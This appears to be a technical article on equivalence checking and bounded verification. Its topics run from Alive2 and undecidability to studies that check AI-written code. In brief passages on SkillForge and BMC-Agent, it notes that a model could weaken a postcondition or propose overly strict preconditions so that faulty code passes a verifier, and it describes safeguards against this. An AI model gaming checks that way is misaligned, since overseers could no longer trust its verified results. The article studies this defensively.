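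To find out what Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 bugs at random from reports by other people. Alive2 detected 29. It missed five because its environment model assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if the caller has given it their address. It missed only one because of the loop bound, as that bug took about 65,000 iterations to appear. The remaining bug involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 did not support.

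Complete programs were much harder for Alive2 to check than LLVM's small tests. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including SQLite and gzip, and collected about 24,400 pairs of functions that differed before and after optimisation. Alive2 confirmed about 5,400 pairs and found violations in 84. More than half of the pairs used features Alive2 did not support, and about 5,500 timed out. Raising the solver's time limit from one minute to five increased the number of confirmed pairs by less than 5%.

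A validator removes the need to trust the translator, but people then have to trust the validator and its solver. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that made the SMT solver Z3 give wrong answers.

LLVM's developers now widely use Alive2 to vet proposed optimisations before accepting them, according to Liao and colleagues. A developer writes the code before the change as a small function `src` and the code after it as a function `tgt`. If the optimisation is valid only under some condition, `src` states that condition as an assumption. Alive2 has a web version, so most developers don't need to install it.

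Translation validation works best for small changes to code without loops. Even for such code, Alive2 can only check integers of a fixed width, so an optimisation meant for every width needs a separate check for each. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which a language model writes proofs in Lean, partly to cover all widths at once.

### When the two programs store data differently

Alive2 compares two functions that take the same arguments in the same form. A translation from C to Rust usually changes that form, and the difference remains after Kim and colleagues compile both programs to LLVM IR. For example, a C program can store the list 3, 5, 3 as an array and handle it with a pointer to the first number and a separate variable for the length. A Rust program would often use a `Vec`, a 24-byte record that contains the address of the numbers, the length and the capacity (the amount of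 space reserved). A byte-by-byte comparison would fail because the addresses differ and the C program has nothing that corresponds to the capacity.

Kim and colleagues relate both forms to an *abstract value*, in this case the list [3, 5, 3]. The C array represents this list if the length is 3 and the three cells starting at the pointer contain 3, 5 and 3. The `Vec` represents it if its length is 3 and the first three cells at its stored address contain the same numbers. Neither the address nor the capacity affects which list it represents. They define similar relations for other kinds of data:

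| Abstract value | In C | In Rust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List | array, or pointer and length | slice, array or `Vec` |
| String | characters followed by a zero byte | `&str` or `Vec` of characters |
| Record | `struct` | `struct` |
| Table | two-dimensional array | `Vec` of `Vec`s |
| File | `FILE*` | `File` |

The comparison starts by storing the same abstract value in both forms. It then runs the two functions, reads the results back as abstract values and compares those. In between, the proof has to show that the two forms continue to represent the same abstract value. The `sort` function in the C example takes pointers to the start and end of an array, while Rust's takes a pointer and a length. Both put the abstract list in order. If the array and the `Vec` represented the same list before the calls, they still do afterwards, and the proof doesn't need to examine the sorting code.

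Equivalence checking also requires matching the two functions' arguments, since two arguments in C may correspond to one in Rust. Kim and colleagues leave this to an AI agent. A mistake in the matching can produce false counterexamples. For example, if a checker chooses the C array and its length independently, it can pass a length of 10 with an array of three numbers. The C function then reads past the end of the array, which no correct caller would make it do.

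Even when the data match, requiring strict equality rejects correct translations. Suppose a C function reads `a[i]` without checking i, and its Rust translation panics (stops with an error) when i is out of range. The C program has undefined behaviour for such an i, so the first clause of refinement allows the panic, but a check for equal results would report a difference. Kim and colleagues traced 32 false counterexamples from VERT, an earlier C-to-Rust checker, to this cause.

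The gap between the two forms is even wider when the target is machine code, which has no named variables. Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, compare C functions with the x86 code that a compiler generates. In one example, a C function stores Fibonacci numbers in a local array and counts with a variable i. In the machine code, the array occupies part of the stack, and i is kept only in a processor register, so it has no address. Their validator adds notes to the machine code that mark where each C variable's lifetime begins and ends, and uses them to relate the two programs. It assumes that the machine code never runs out of stack space.

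Kim and colleagues avoid machine code by making the comparison in LLVM IR, and extend the result in both directions with a chain of refinements:

> Rust machine code ⊑ Rust IR ⊑ C IR ⊑ C source

Here A ⊑ B means A refines B. The proof establishes the middle refinement, and the outer two hold if the compilers are correct. The bugs that Alive2 found were in LLVM's IR optimiser, so this assumption carries some risk.

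Comparing programs in LLVM IR can also make a correct translation look wrong. One of the C programs creates an array whose size depends on `sum + 1`. When `sum` is 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows, and C allows the translation to do anything. But the compiler left out the `nsw` flag, so in the C program's IR the addition wraps around, and the program allocates an array of 2³¹ columns. The Rust translation panics for the same input, so the IR comparison reports a counterexample, although the translation is correct with respect to the C source. Kim and colleagues therefore advise users to review each counterexample before treating the translation as faulty.

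## What theory rules out, and when a finite check covers every input

The checkers described so far fail when a solver runs out of time or a program uses an unsupported feature. Better tools can make these failures rarer, but no tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why no checker can decide every case

Let M be any program that takes no input. Anyone can build the function `Q` below from M and compare `Q` with the function `Z`, which always returns 0.

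```python
def Q(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(M, n) else 0

def Z(n):
    return 0
```

Here `halts_within` runs M for up to n steps and returns whether it halted. `Q` always returns a value because it runs M for a limited number of steps. If M never halts, `Q` returns 0 for every n and is equivalent to `Z`. If M halts after 5,000 steps, `Q` returns 1 from n = 5,000 onwards. The two functions are therefore equivalent exactly when M never halts. A checker that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide whether any given M halts, which Turing proved impossible.

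Equivalence can be hard to prove even for short programs. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose M checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts at the first number that isn't such a sum. M is a few lines long, but proving `Q` equivalent to `Z` would prove the conjecture.

Showing that two programs differ is easier than showing that they are equivalent. A checker can run `Q` and `Z` on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if they differ anywhere, it will eventually reach an n where their outputs differ. This works for any two programs that always terminate. If one program returns an answer and the other runs forever, the checker may never detect the difference, because it cannot distinguish a program that never stops from a slow one.

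No similar search can confirm every equivalence. If one existed, running it alongside the search for differences would decide equivalence, which is impossible, because one of the two would always finish. Any checker that never wrongly reports agreement must therefore miss some pairs of equivalent programs, however long it runs. This applies to proof assistants too, since a computer could list all valid proofs until it found the right one.

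It also follows that no algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every program. If one could, it would return a bound B for `Q` and `Z` such that agreement on all inputs up to B proves agreement everywhere. Running `Q` on 0 to B would then show whether M ever halts. Thresholds do exist for particular families of programs, but they can be enormous. For two-symbol Turing machines with five states, the threshold is 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration proved this in 2024 using the proof assistant now called Rocq. With six states, the threshold exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

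### Rice's theorem and its limit

Rice proved a more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Returns a sorted list" and "is equivalent to `reference`" are both such properties. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, so a checker can reliably identify loop-free programs and treat them separately.

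Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. It does not rule out a proof for any particular program, and people have proved many programs correct. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes answering "don't know", though its usefulness in practice depends on how often it has to.

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, which makes halting decidable in principle. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no further input must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for as many steps as it has possible states. This is impractical even for one kilobyte of memory, whose 8,192 bits give 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable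 universe.

### The cost without loops

Code without loops is easier to check, but checking it can still be hard. If the code works on fixed-width numbers, a checker can translate it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Deciding whether two such circuits are equivalent is *coNP-complete*. This means that if two circuits differ, an input that shows the difference can be checked quickly, but nobody knows how to give a short proof for every pair that is equivalent.

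A fast method for checking whether any two circuits are equivalent would also solve every SAT problem quickly, because a formula has no solution exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If programs can loop but their memory is fixed, checking equivalence becomes PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still.

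*Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) distinguishes six notions of equivalence, including agreement on results wherever both programs terminate, agreement on which inputs make them terminate, and agreement on a whole sequence of outputs. Of the six, only *k-equivalence* is decidable, and only for variables with finitely many values. Two programs are k-equivalent if they agree on all executions in which no loop runs more than k times and no recursion goes deeper than k, which is exactly what a bounded equivalence check establishes.

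### When a bound is large enough

Sometimes k-equivalence implies equivalence on every input. Loop-free code on fixed-width numbers has no executions beyond the bound, so a completed check covers every input. The same is true when every loop has a known maximum number of iterations, as in the bit-counting functions, and the bound reaches it. A checker can test whether it has reached that maximum. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) call this test the *forward condition* in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*. It serves the same purpose as an unwinding assertion.

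A system with finitely many states always has a completeness threshold. Each state has a shortest route to every other state it can reach, and the number of steps in the longest of these routes is the system's *diameter*. Any reachable bad state can be reached within that many steps, so a search to that depth finds it. But the diameter can be very large. A 32-bit counter that goes up by one at each step has a diameter of more than four billion.

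Programs that accept arrays of any length have infinitely many states, and usually an infinite diameter. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, therefore looked for thresholds in the size of the input instead of the length of the run. Their basic program reads from an array `a` of size s, where L, R and Z are constants:

```
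for i from L to s - R:      # both ends included
    read a[i + Z]
```

The loop runs only if s ≥ L + R. In that case, i starts at L and ends at s − R, so the program reads before the start of the array if

> L + Z < 0

and past its end if s − R + Z ≥ s, which simplifies to

> Z ≥ R

Neither condition depends on s, so if the program is safe for one size of at least L + R, it is safe for every size, and checking one such size is enough.

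The choice of size matters, though. With L = 0, R = 2 and Z = 2, the loop does nothing for arrays of size 0 or 1, so a check limited to those sizes passes. At size 2, the program fails because it tries to read a[2], which is outside the array. It also fails for every larger size.

In *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) extended the method to a program that sorts an array by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order. They first removed the parts of the program that could not affect whether an array access was safe, including the outer loop that repeats the passes. They then worked out which array sizes could expose each remaining error. With one natural choice of constants, checking size 2 alone proves that the sort never reads or writes outside the array, whatever its size.

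The memory check doesn't prove that the program sorts correctly. The positions it accesses depend only on the array's size, but the final order depends on all the numbers in the array. A sort that made only one pass would satisfy the same check and sort every two-element array correctly, but it would turn [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3].

A threshold for one part of a program can also help with checking the rest. Suppose the program handles a list as well as the array, and the checker can manage sizes up to 10 for both. If size 2 is enough for the array, the checker can use the time saved to check longer lists, perhaps up to size 15. So far the method covers only programs that neither allocate nor free memory, and Reinhard and colleagues did the key simplifications by hand.

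### k-induction

Induction can cover runs of any length without a completeness threshold. Let I(s) mean that the program can start in state s, and let T(s, s′) mean that one step takes it from s to s′. To prove that a property P holds in every reachable state, *k-induction* checks two formulas:

> Base: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ⇒ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁)
>
> Step: P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⇒ P(sₖ)

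The base formula is a bounded check of the first k states. In the step formula, s₀ can be any state, including one the program never reaches. If k states in a row satisfy P, the next one must satisfy it too. Each formula describes a fixed number of steps, so a solver can handle it, but together they prove P for runs of any length. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction, the kind Necula's validator used.

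Induction with a larger k can prove more properties. An example in *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) starts with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2. Each step rotates the values, so x takes y's value, y takes z's, and z takes x's. The property is x ≠ y. Ordinary induction fails because the state (0, 1, 1) satisfies the property but the next state, (1, 1, 0), does not. The program never reaches (0, 1, 1), but the step formula doesn't exclude it. With k = 3, the induction step assumes the property for three states in a row. All three values must then be different, so the property also holds in the next state.

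Often no k is large enough. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the property is that it never equals 7. The counter is always even, so the property holds. But the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 is a counterexample to the step formula for k = 3, and starting the sequence further back gives a counterexample for any larger k. If the counter is a 32-bit number that wraps around, k = 2³¹ would work, but that is too large to be practical.

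The remedy is to add an *invariant*, a fact that is true in every reachable state. "The counter is even" is easy to prove by ordinary induction, and adding it makes the step succeed at k = 1. According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), software properties often fail the step for every k, so adding invariants has become standard practice. Finding invariants is hard to automate. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the bounded model checker of that name, describes using a language model to propose them. The checker uses a proposed invariant only after proving it, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot make a false property pass.

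If the step fails, the result does not show whether P is true. The checker can try a larger k or search for another invariant.

### The 0–1 principle

For certain sorting programs, checking lists of zeros and ones is enough. A *comparator* takes the numbers in two positions and puts the smaller one first. A *comparator network* is a fixed sequence of comparators that doesn't depend on the input. This one sorts any four numbers:

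> (1, 2), (3, 4), (1, 3), (2, 4), (2, 3)

By the *0–1 principle*, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers. Checking a network with four positions therefore takes 16 tests. Checking one with 16 positions takes 65,536, whereas 16 different numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders.

To see why, suppose that a network fails on some list of numbers and outputs a number b directly before a smaller number c. Suppose we then replace every input number by 1 if it is at least b, and by 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator outputs the zeros and ones that correspond to its original output. The final output therefore has a 1 where b was and a 0 where c was, which means the network also fails to sort a list of zeros and ones.

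For example, if the network above lacks its last comparator, the other four leave the list 0, 1, 0, 1 unchanged, so one of the 16 tests exposes the fault.

The principle depends on the program being a comparator network. A function that counts the zeros in a list, then returns that many zeros followed by ones, passes every test on zeros and ones but cannot sort 3, 1, 2. Sorting routines that an AI system discovers by searching through machine instructions may not be comparator networks, so anyone relying on the principle has to show first that the routine is one.

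### Replacing recursive calls with the same unknown function

Godlin and Strichman found a rule that often proves two recursive functions equivalent with a single loop-free query. Consider two ways to add the numbers from 1 to n:

```c
unsigned sum_a(unsigned n) {
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    return n + sum_a(n - 1);
}

unsigned sum_b(unsigned n) {
    unsigned r = 0;
    if (n > 0) r = sum_b(n - 1) + n;
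    return r;
}
```

A bounded check that unrolls ten levels of recursion covers n only up to about ten, and covering every 32-bit n would take more than four billion levels. The rule instead replaces both recursive calls with calls to the same unknown function, U:

> A(n) = 0 if n = 0, and otherwise n + U(n − 1)
>
> B(n) = U(n − 1) + n if n > 0, and otherwise 0

The only constraint on U is that it gives equal results for equal arguments. The solver searches for an n and a U for which A(n) ≠ B(n). There are none, since both are 0 when n = 0, and otherwise they add the same two numbers in a different order. The rule then implies that `sum_a` and `sum_b` return the same result on every input for which both terminate.

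Induction on the depth of the recursion justifies assuming that the recursive calls agree in order to prove that the functions agree. When neither function makes a recursive call, the query compares the real results without using U. If the functions agree whenever the recursion is at most d levels deep, then in a run with d + 1 levels, the recursive calls return equal results for equal arguments, because they are at most d levels deep. These calls therefore behave like some U, and since the query covered every possible U, the functions also agree at d + 1 levels.

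The induction works only if the recursion has a finite depth. This version shows what can go wrong otherwise:

```c
unsigned sum_c(unsigned n) {
    if (n == 0) return 0;
    sum_c(n);                  // ignores the result
    return n + sum_c(n - 1);
}
```

For any n above 0, `sum_c` calls itself with the same n and never returns. But once U replaces the calls, the extra call has no effect, and the query finds no difference from `sum_a`. The conclusion is still true, because 0 is the only input on which both functions terminate, and they agree there. Even so, a program that used `sum_c` in place of `sum_a` would hang whenever n was above 0.

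Godlin and Strichman have a separate rule for this problem, which also requires the two functions to make their recursive calls under the same conditions and with the same arguments. `sum_a` and `sum_b` meet this requirement, so each terminates exactly when the other does, though the rule doesn't show that either terminates. `sum_c` makes an extra call, so it doesn't meet the requirement. *Proving mutual termination* (2015) describes a prototype that applies rules of this kind to whole programs, one pair of functions at a time.

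The main example in Godlin and Strichman's paper is Euclid's algorithm, which Kani could not check within an hour. With the rule, the solver compares one round from each of the two versions of the algorithm, so the query contains one remainder operation per version, however many rounds the functions take.

*Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) explains how a tool called RVT applies the rule to larger programs. RVT first turns every loop into a recursive function. It then uses CBMC to check each pair of functions, starting with those that call no others and working up to their callers. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces calls to either function with calls to the same unknown function.

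### When the calls do not match

The rule usually fails when the two functions make different recursive calls. Sayedoff and Strichman give an example of two functions that compute Fibonacci numbers. For n = 4, one calls itself with 3 and 2, while the other calls itself with 2 and 1. The solver can assign any value to U(3), so it finds a difference where none exists. Replacing the call for n − 1 in the first function with a copy of the function's body makes both functions call themselves with n − 2 and n − 3, and a proof becomes possible. Their method looks for such replacements automatically.

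No replacement helps when one function adds up an array from the front and the other from the back, because their recursive calls never match. The bit-counting functions have a similar problem, since their loops run different numbers of times. A bounded check compares them easily, so neither method is better for all programs.

A language model could well replace `sum_a` with the formula `n * (n + 1) / 2`. The rule cannot prove the two equivalent, because the formula makes no recursive call. The solver might set n = 2 and U(1) = 17, so that `sum_a` appears to return 19 while the formula returns 3. The real `sum_a` also returns 3, so this counterexample is spurious. A failed query may mean only that the solver assigned U values that differ from the real function's.

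The two differ at n = 65,536, where the product n * (n + 1) no longer fits in 32 bits and the formula returns 32,768 instead of 2,147,516,416. They agree on every smaller n, so a bounded check that unrolled the recursion a thousand times would not reveal the error.

Godlin and Strichman argue in *Regression verification* that similar programs are often easier to compare than to verify separately. Nobody has to write a specification, the work divides naturally into pairs of functions, and the equality of the two programs' results serves as the invariant in most practical cases. These advantages depend on similar structure, so an AI-written port that keeps the original functions and loops can benefit from them, but a rewrite with a different algorithm generally cannot.

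### The small scope hypothesis

Many programs fit none of these cases, but people still check them with small bounds. They usually justify this with the *small scope hypothesis*, the conjecture that a high proportion of errors show up on some small input. The hypothesis cannot hold for every program, since if M halts after a billion steps, `Q` and `Z` agree on every n below a billion. The question is whether it holds for the mistakes programmers actually make.

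Researchers have tested this with *mutants*, which are copies of a working program with small, deliberate errors. They run each mutant on every input up to some size and check whether its results ever differ from the original's. Andoni and colleagues did this in 2002 for Java programs that handle complex data structures. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) applied the same method to programs that describe a problem as logical rules and leave a solver to find the answers. It used 20 problems from a solver competition, with up to 300 mutants of each program.

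They measured the size of an input, or its *scope*, by the number of different constants in it, such as the nodes and colours in a graph-colouring problem. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Share of mutants caught at each scope |
| --- | --- |
| Reachability | 25% at 1, 96% at 2, 100% at 3 |
| Graph colouring | 22% at 2, 43% at 3, 95% at 4 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at 5, 77% at 6, 78% at 7 |
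| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 82% at 8, 82% at 9, 87% at 10 |

Small inputs were clearly effective, and some of the undetected mutants could not have been caught because the change had not affected the program's behaviour. But a scope that is slightly too small can be almost useless. For the labyrinth problem, a check at scope 7 would have passed 93% of the mutants, most of which failed at scope 8.

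It is also hard to tell when the scope is large enough. When a larger scope caught no more faulty mutants, Oetsch and colleagues took this as a hint that they had caught nearly all of them, and then inspected at least a sample of the remaining mutants by hand. The Tower of Hanoi results show why inspection is necessary, since the catch rate stayed the same from scope 8 to 9 and then rose again. Oetsch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given scope is sufficient, even for programs with simple rules that contain no negation.

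But the program's text can suggest how large a scope is needed. In these experiments, the necessary scope was only a few more than the sum of the number of constants already in the program and the largest number of variables in any rule. Similarly, a 100-element buffer in a C program is a good reason to check lists with more than 100 elements.

Research on other kinds of software also supports the hypothesis. *Etna* (2026) compares tools that test programs on random inputs. For search trees, small trees were generally enough to find the bugs, and larger ones made some bugs harder to find. One reason is that some properties involve several inputs that have to be related, and inputs chosen independently at random seldom are. An exhaustive check doesn't have this problem, because it includes every combination within the bound.

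*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related idea on programs that compute large arrays of numbers. The tool Dirigo compares two such programs one output position at a time. Of the 226 bugs it found, 218 were visible at the first position it tried. Two others appeared at only about 0.3% and 0.1% of positions. Dirigo's search heuristic found them after 32 and 1,289 positions, while checking positions in order had found neither after 668 and 9,083. These figures cover only bugs that Dirigo found, so they may underestimate how many are rare.

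The test of Alive2 on bugs reported by other people avoids that bias. Alive2 missed seven of those bugs, only one of them because of the loop bound.

Mutants imitate slips in otherwise correct programs, and most of this evidence concerns code written by people. Language models may make different mistakes, such as the wrong formula for the sum, which first fails at 65,536. The hypothesis also does not cover faults hidden on purpose. A bounded check can catch a fault that occurs only for one particular 64-bit number, because the solver covers every value within the bound. But anyone who knows that the check stops at lists of 100 elements can make the fault depend on the 101st.

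## Experiments on AI-written code

Most of the bugs in the experiments so far were human mistakes or deliberate mutations. Newer studies apply similar checks to code that language models wrote. Checking is easiest when a model rewrites an existing program, because the original can serve as the reference.

### Loops rewritten for vector hardware

Compilers convert ordinary loops to use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, when they can show that the change is safe. They give up on loops like this one, adapted from the TSVC collection that Jelvani and colleagues also used:

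```c
for (int i = 0; i + 1 < n; i++) {
    a[i] = a[i] * c[i];
    b[i] = b[i] + a[i + 1] * d[i];
}
```

Each iteration reads `a[i + 1]`, which the next iteration overwrites. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler all leave the loop as it is because of this. GPT-4 avoided the problem by loading eight old values of `a[i]` and eight of `a[i + 1]` before storing any results. Its version ran about twice as fast as the code from Intel's compiler and eight times as fast as the code from GCC.

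Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, asked GPT-4 to rewrite 149 such loops. They ran each rewrite and its original on random arrays and compared the results. With one attempt per loop, 72 rewrites passed. With up to 100 attempts, 125 loops had at least one rewrite that passed. They then compared these 125 with the originals in Alive2, and tried simpler queries on the loops that Alive2 could not decide:

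| Check | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 unrolls the loops | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Original loop unrolled in C first | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| One array element at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

Altogether they proved 57 rewrites correct (38%), refuted 61 (41%) and left 31 undecided (21%). Of the 125 that had passed the tests, Alive2 refuted 37, or 30%.

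Unrolling the original loop in C made the queries smaller. Taneja and colleagues assumed that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number of elements the vector loop handles per round, usually eight. With eight, the original loop can stop only after every eighth iteration, so the query can leave out the other seven tests of the loop condition. Checking one array element at a time works only if each iteration accesses only its own position in the arrays. They could confirm this for only five of the remaining 36 loops.

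One of the refuted rewrites came from a loop that reads `c[i]` only when `b[i]` is zero or negative. GPT-4's version reads eight elements of `c` in every iteration and discards the ones it doesn't need. These extra reads can cause undefined behaviour that the original avoids. The random tests missed this because it doesn't show in every run. A caller whose arrays all have the same length would probably never notice, so the 30% may include rewrites that work for every real caller.

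The 57 proofs cover only one round of the vector loop, which usually means eight elements. Another loop in the collection multiplies each `b[i]` by a number that starts at 2 and grows by 2 in each iteration. GPT-4's correct version starts with the eight multipliers 2, 4, 6, ..., 16 and adds 16 to each after every round. If it added 2 instead, the first eight results would still be right and the check would pass. A test on a longer array would expose this mistake, so here the random tests cover some of what the bounded check leaves out.

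The proofs also assume that the arrays do not overlap. Without this assumption, Alive2 rejects even a correct vector version of `a[i] = b[i] + 1`. If `b` starts one element before `a`, then `b[i]` is the same location as `a[i - 1]`, so each iteration of the original loop uses the result of the previous one. A vector version reads eight old values instead. Callers who want vector code normally have separate arrays, but the generated function does not enforce this.

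GPT-4 dates from 2023, and TSVC is a public collection of short loops, so these shares are a poor guide to how well current models would do on new code.

### Database queries checked on every small database

Language models also translate questions in plain English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The benchmark BIRD runs each generated query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and counts the generated query as correct if both return the same set of rows. But two queries that are not equivalent can return the same rows on that database by chance.

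A solver can search for a database on which they differ. Suppose a table has a single row with an unknown number x in its `id` column. One query selects the rows with id > 1 and the other selects those with id > 2. The results differ exactly when

> (x > 1) ≠ (x > 2)

and the solver returns x = 2. For larger tables, the formula has a separate set of unknowns for each row, and the bound is the maximum number of rows per table. The checker in *VeriEQL* (2024) also takes account of integrity constraints, which are rules about what a database may contain, such as "no two patients have the same ID". These rules belong to the input class D. Without them, the solver could return a database that cannot occur.

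Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, extended this checker to handle more operations on dates and text. They collected the answers of ten systems to BIRD's 1,533 development questions and checked every query that had passed the official test, with a bound of five rows per table. Whenever the solver returned a database, they ran both queries on it in an ordinary database program, which confirmed between 93% and 96% of the differences. They also tried each of these databases on the other systems' answers to the same question. These are the results for the five systems that had scored highest on the official test:

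| System | Accuracy, official test | Accuracy after the search | Change in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSC-SQL, 32B model | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1st to 4th |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2nd to 1st |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3rd to 6th |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4th to 2nd |
| CSC-SQL, 7B model | 69.2% | 58.0% | 5th to 3rd |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points across all ten systems. For the larger version of CSC-SQL, 207 (19%) of the 1,094 queries that had passed the official test differed from the reference.

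Actual agreement with the references could be even lower, because Klopfenstein and colleagues count a query as correct unless they find a difference. The queries they count as correct include those on which the solver ran out of time and those among the 3% to 6% that use unsupported SQL features.

To see whether five rows were enough, they repeated the search on CSC-SQL's queries with bounds from one to seven. Going from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three exposed hardly any more. This supports the small scope hypothesis for typical questions. The hypothesis wouldn't hold for a query that asks which groups have more than ten rows, because on a five-row table the answer is always empty.

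The fall in accuracy measures disagreement with the reference queries, and many of those were wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the counterexamples for 50 of CSC-SQL's queries by hand. They blamed the reference in more than half of the cases, the generated query in 26%, and an ambiguous question in 10%. The official test overstated CSC-SQL's agreement with the references by 13.5 points. If the sample is representative, mistakes in the generated queries account for only about 3.5 of those points.

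One reference query was supposed to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. A level is normal if the database records it as "-" or "+-". The human annotator wrote the condition like this:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQL evaluates the text '+-' here as a separate condition, which counts as false, so the query wrongly includes patients whose level is '+-' when it should exclude both '-' and '+-'. The error doesn't change the answer on the official test database. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference, including one that correctly excluded both values.

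Another question was how many male patients were tested between 1995 and 1997 and had a particular diagnosis. The reference query counts examinations, so a patient with two examinations counts twice, while the generated query counts each patient once. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings reasonable, since a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients.

On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference on some small database. Manual inspection found 31 faulty references, three ambiguous questions and only two real errors by the systems. When every system disagrees with the reference, the reference is the first thing to inspect. Faulty references may also cause failures on the official test. CSC-SQL and at least eight of the other nine systems failed it on 294 questions. If most of the references for those questions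 are wrong, even a perfect system could not score much above 80%.

The checker supports less of the SQL in Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. Klopfenstein and colleagues tried GPT-5 on 135 of the benchmark's questions, and 57 of the answers passed the official test. The checker could handle only about half of these and refuted eight.

### Programs that meet a specification the model wrote

A wrong reference can make a correct program look faulty. If there is no reference and a model writes both the program and its specification, the specification may be too weak to catch a faulty program. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer states what a function requires of its inputs (its *precondition*) and what it guarantees about its result (its *postcondition*). The verifier then tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition allows, with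 no bound on loops. If a model specifies an absolute-value function with only the postcondition "the result is at least 0", a function that always returns 0 meets the specification.

*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs that pass a verifier also match a reference. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification and a program for each of 178 short English descriptions. If the verifier rejected the result, the system classified the error and prompted the model to make a specific repair, such as adding a missing loop invariant, for up to five rounds. The instructions for writing the program forbade weakening the postcondition, which is an easy way to get an incorrect program past the verifier.

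The verifier accepted 163 of the 178 programs (91.6%). Liu and colleagues then compared each program with a reference from an existing Dafny collection, and 86.5% of all 178 matched. So about nine programs met their own specification but did not match the reference. The gap between the two rates was slightly larger for the ten other methods in the study, ranging from 5.7 to 8.4 percentage points.

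These nine programs may still be correct. To match, a program must have the same outputs as the reference and an equivalent precondition and postcondition. A correct absolute-value function whose postcondition guarantees only a non-negative result would fail to match if the reference's postcondition guaranteed more. Dafny also has to prove the match automatically, and Liu and colleagues do not separately report how many comparisons it could not settle. The gap is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often a verified program did something other than what was described.

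The paper's figures are inconsistent, though, so its results warrant some caution. It analyses 36 tasks that one rival method failed and SkillForge solved, but its main results report only 32 failures for that method in total.

### Contracts that an agent proposes and a solver checks

An operating-system kernel written with a language model usually has neither a reference nor a specification, and it is too large for a bounded model checker to turn into one formula. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, which is built around CBMC and similar checkers and addresses both problems with *contracts*. A contract is a precondition and a postcondition for one function. The tool can check the function against its contract, then use the contract in place of the function when checking the code that calls it.

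Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with a function called `read_u32`. It combines the four bytes `p[0]` to `p[3]` into one 32-bit number, without checking that all four are readable:

1. The model reads the function and its callers, and proposes the precondition that `p` is not null.
2. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` is not null but fewer than four bytes are readable, so `p[3]` is out of bounds.
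3. BMC-Agent looks for a caller that could pass such a pointer and finds none in the program.
4. The model tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes at `p`.
5. CBMC proves the function safe under this precondition. When it checks a caller, it replaces the call to `read_u32` with the contract, and the caller has to guarantee the four bytes.

In the fourth step, a model can make any counterexample disappear by proposing a strict enough precondition, even one that real callers violate. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check, before accepting a change, that no known caller can violate the new condition and that some input still satisfies it. On the VibeOS kernel described below, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed changes in 611 rounds of refinement.

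This check covers only callers inside the program. If other software can call `read_u32` directly, it may pass a buffer that is too short. Sun and colleagues observe that helper functions in AI-written systems code often have this weakness. They omit size and overflow checks, and the code works only because every existing caller happens to pass safe values.

Many counterexamples remain that could never happen in the running system. BMC-Agent filters them in four stages:

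- It reruns the check with the real code of the called functions in place of their contracts.
- It works upwards through the callers, asking the solver at each step whether the caller could supply the harmful values.
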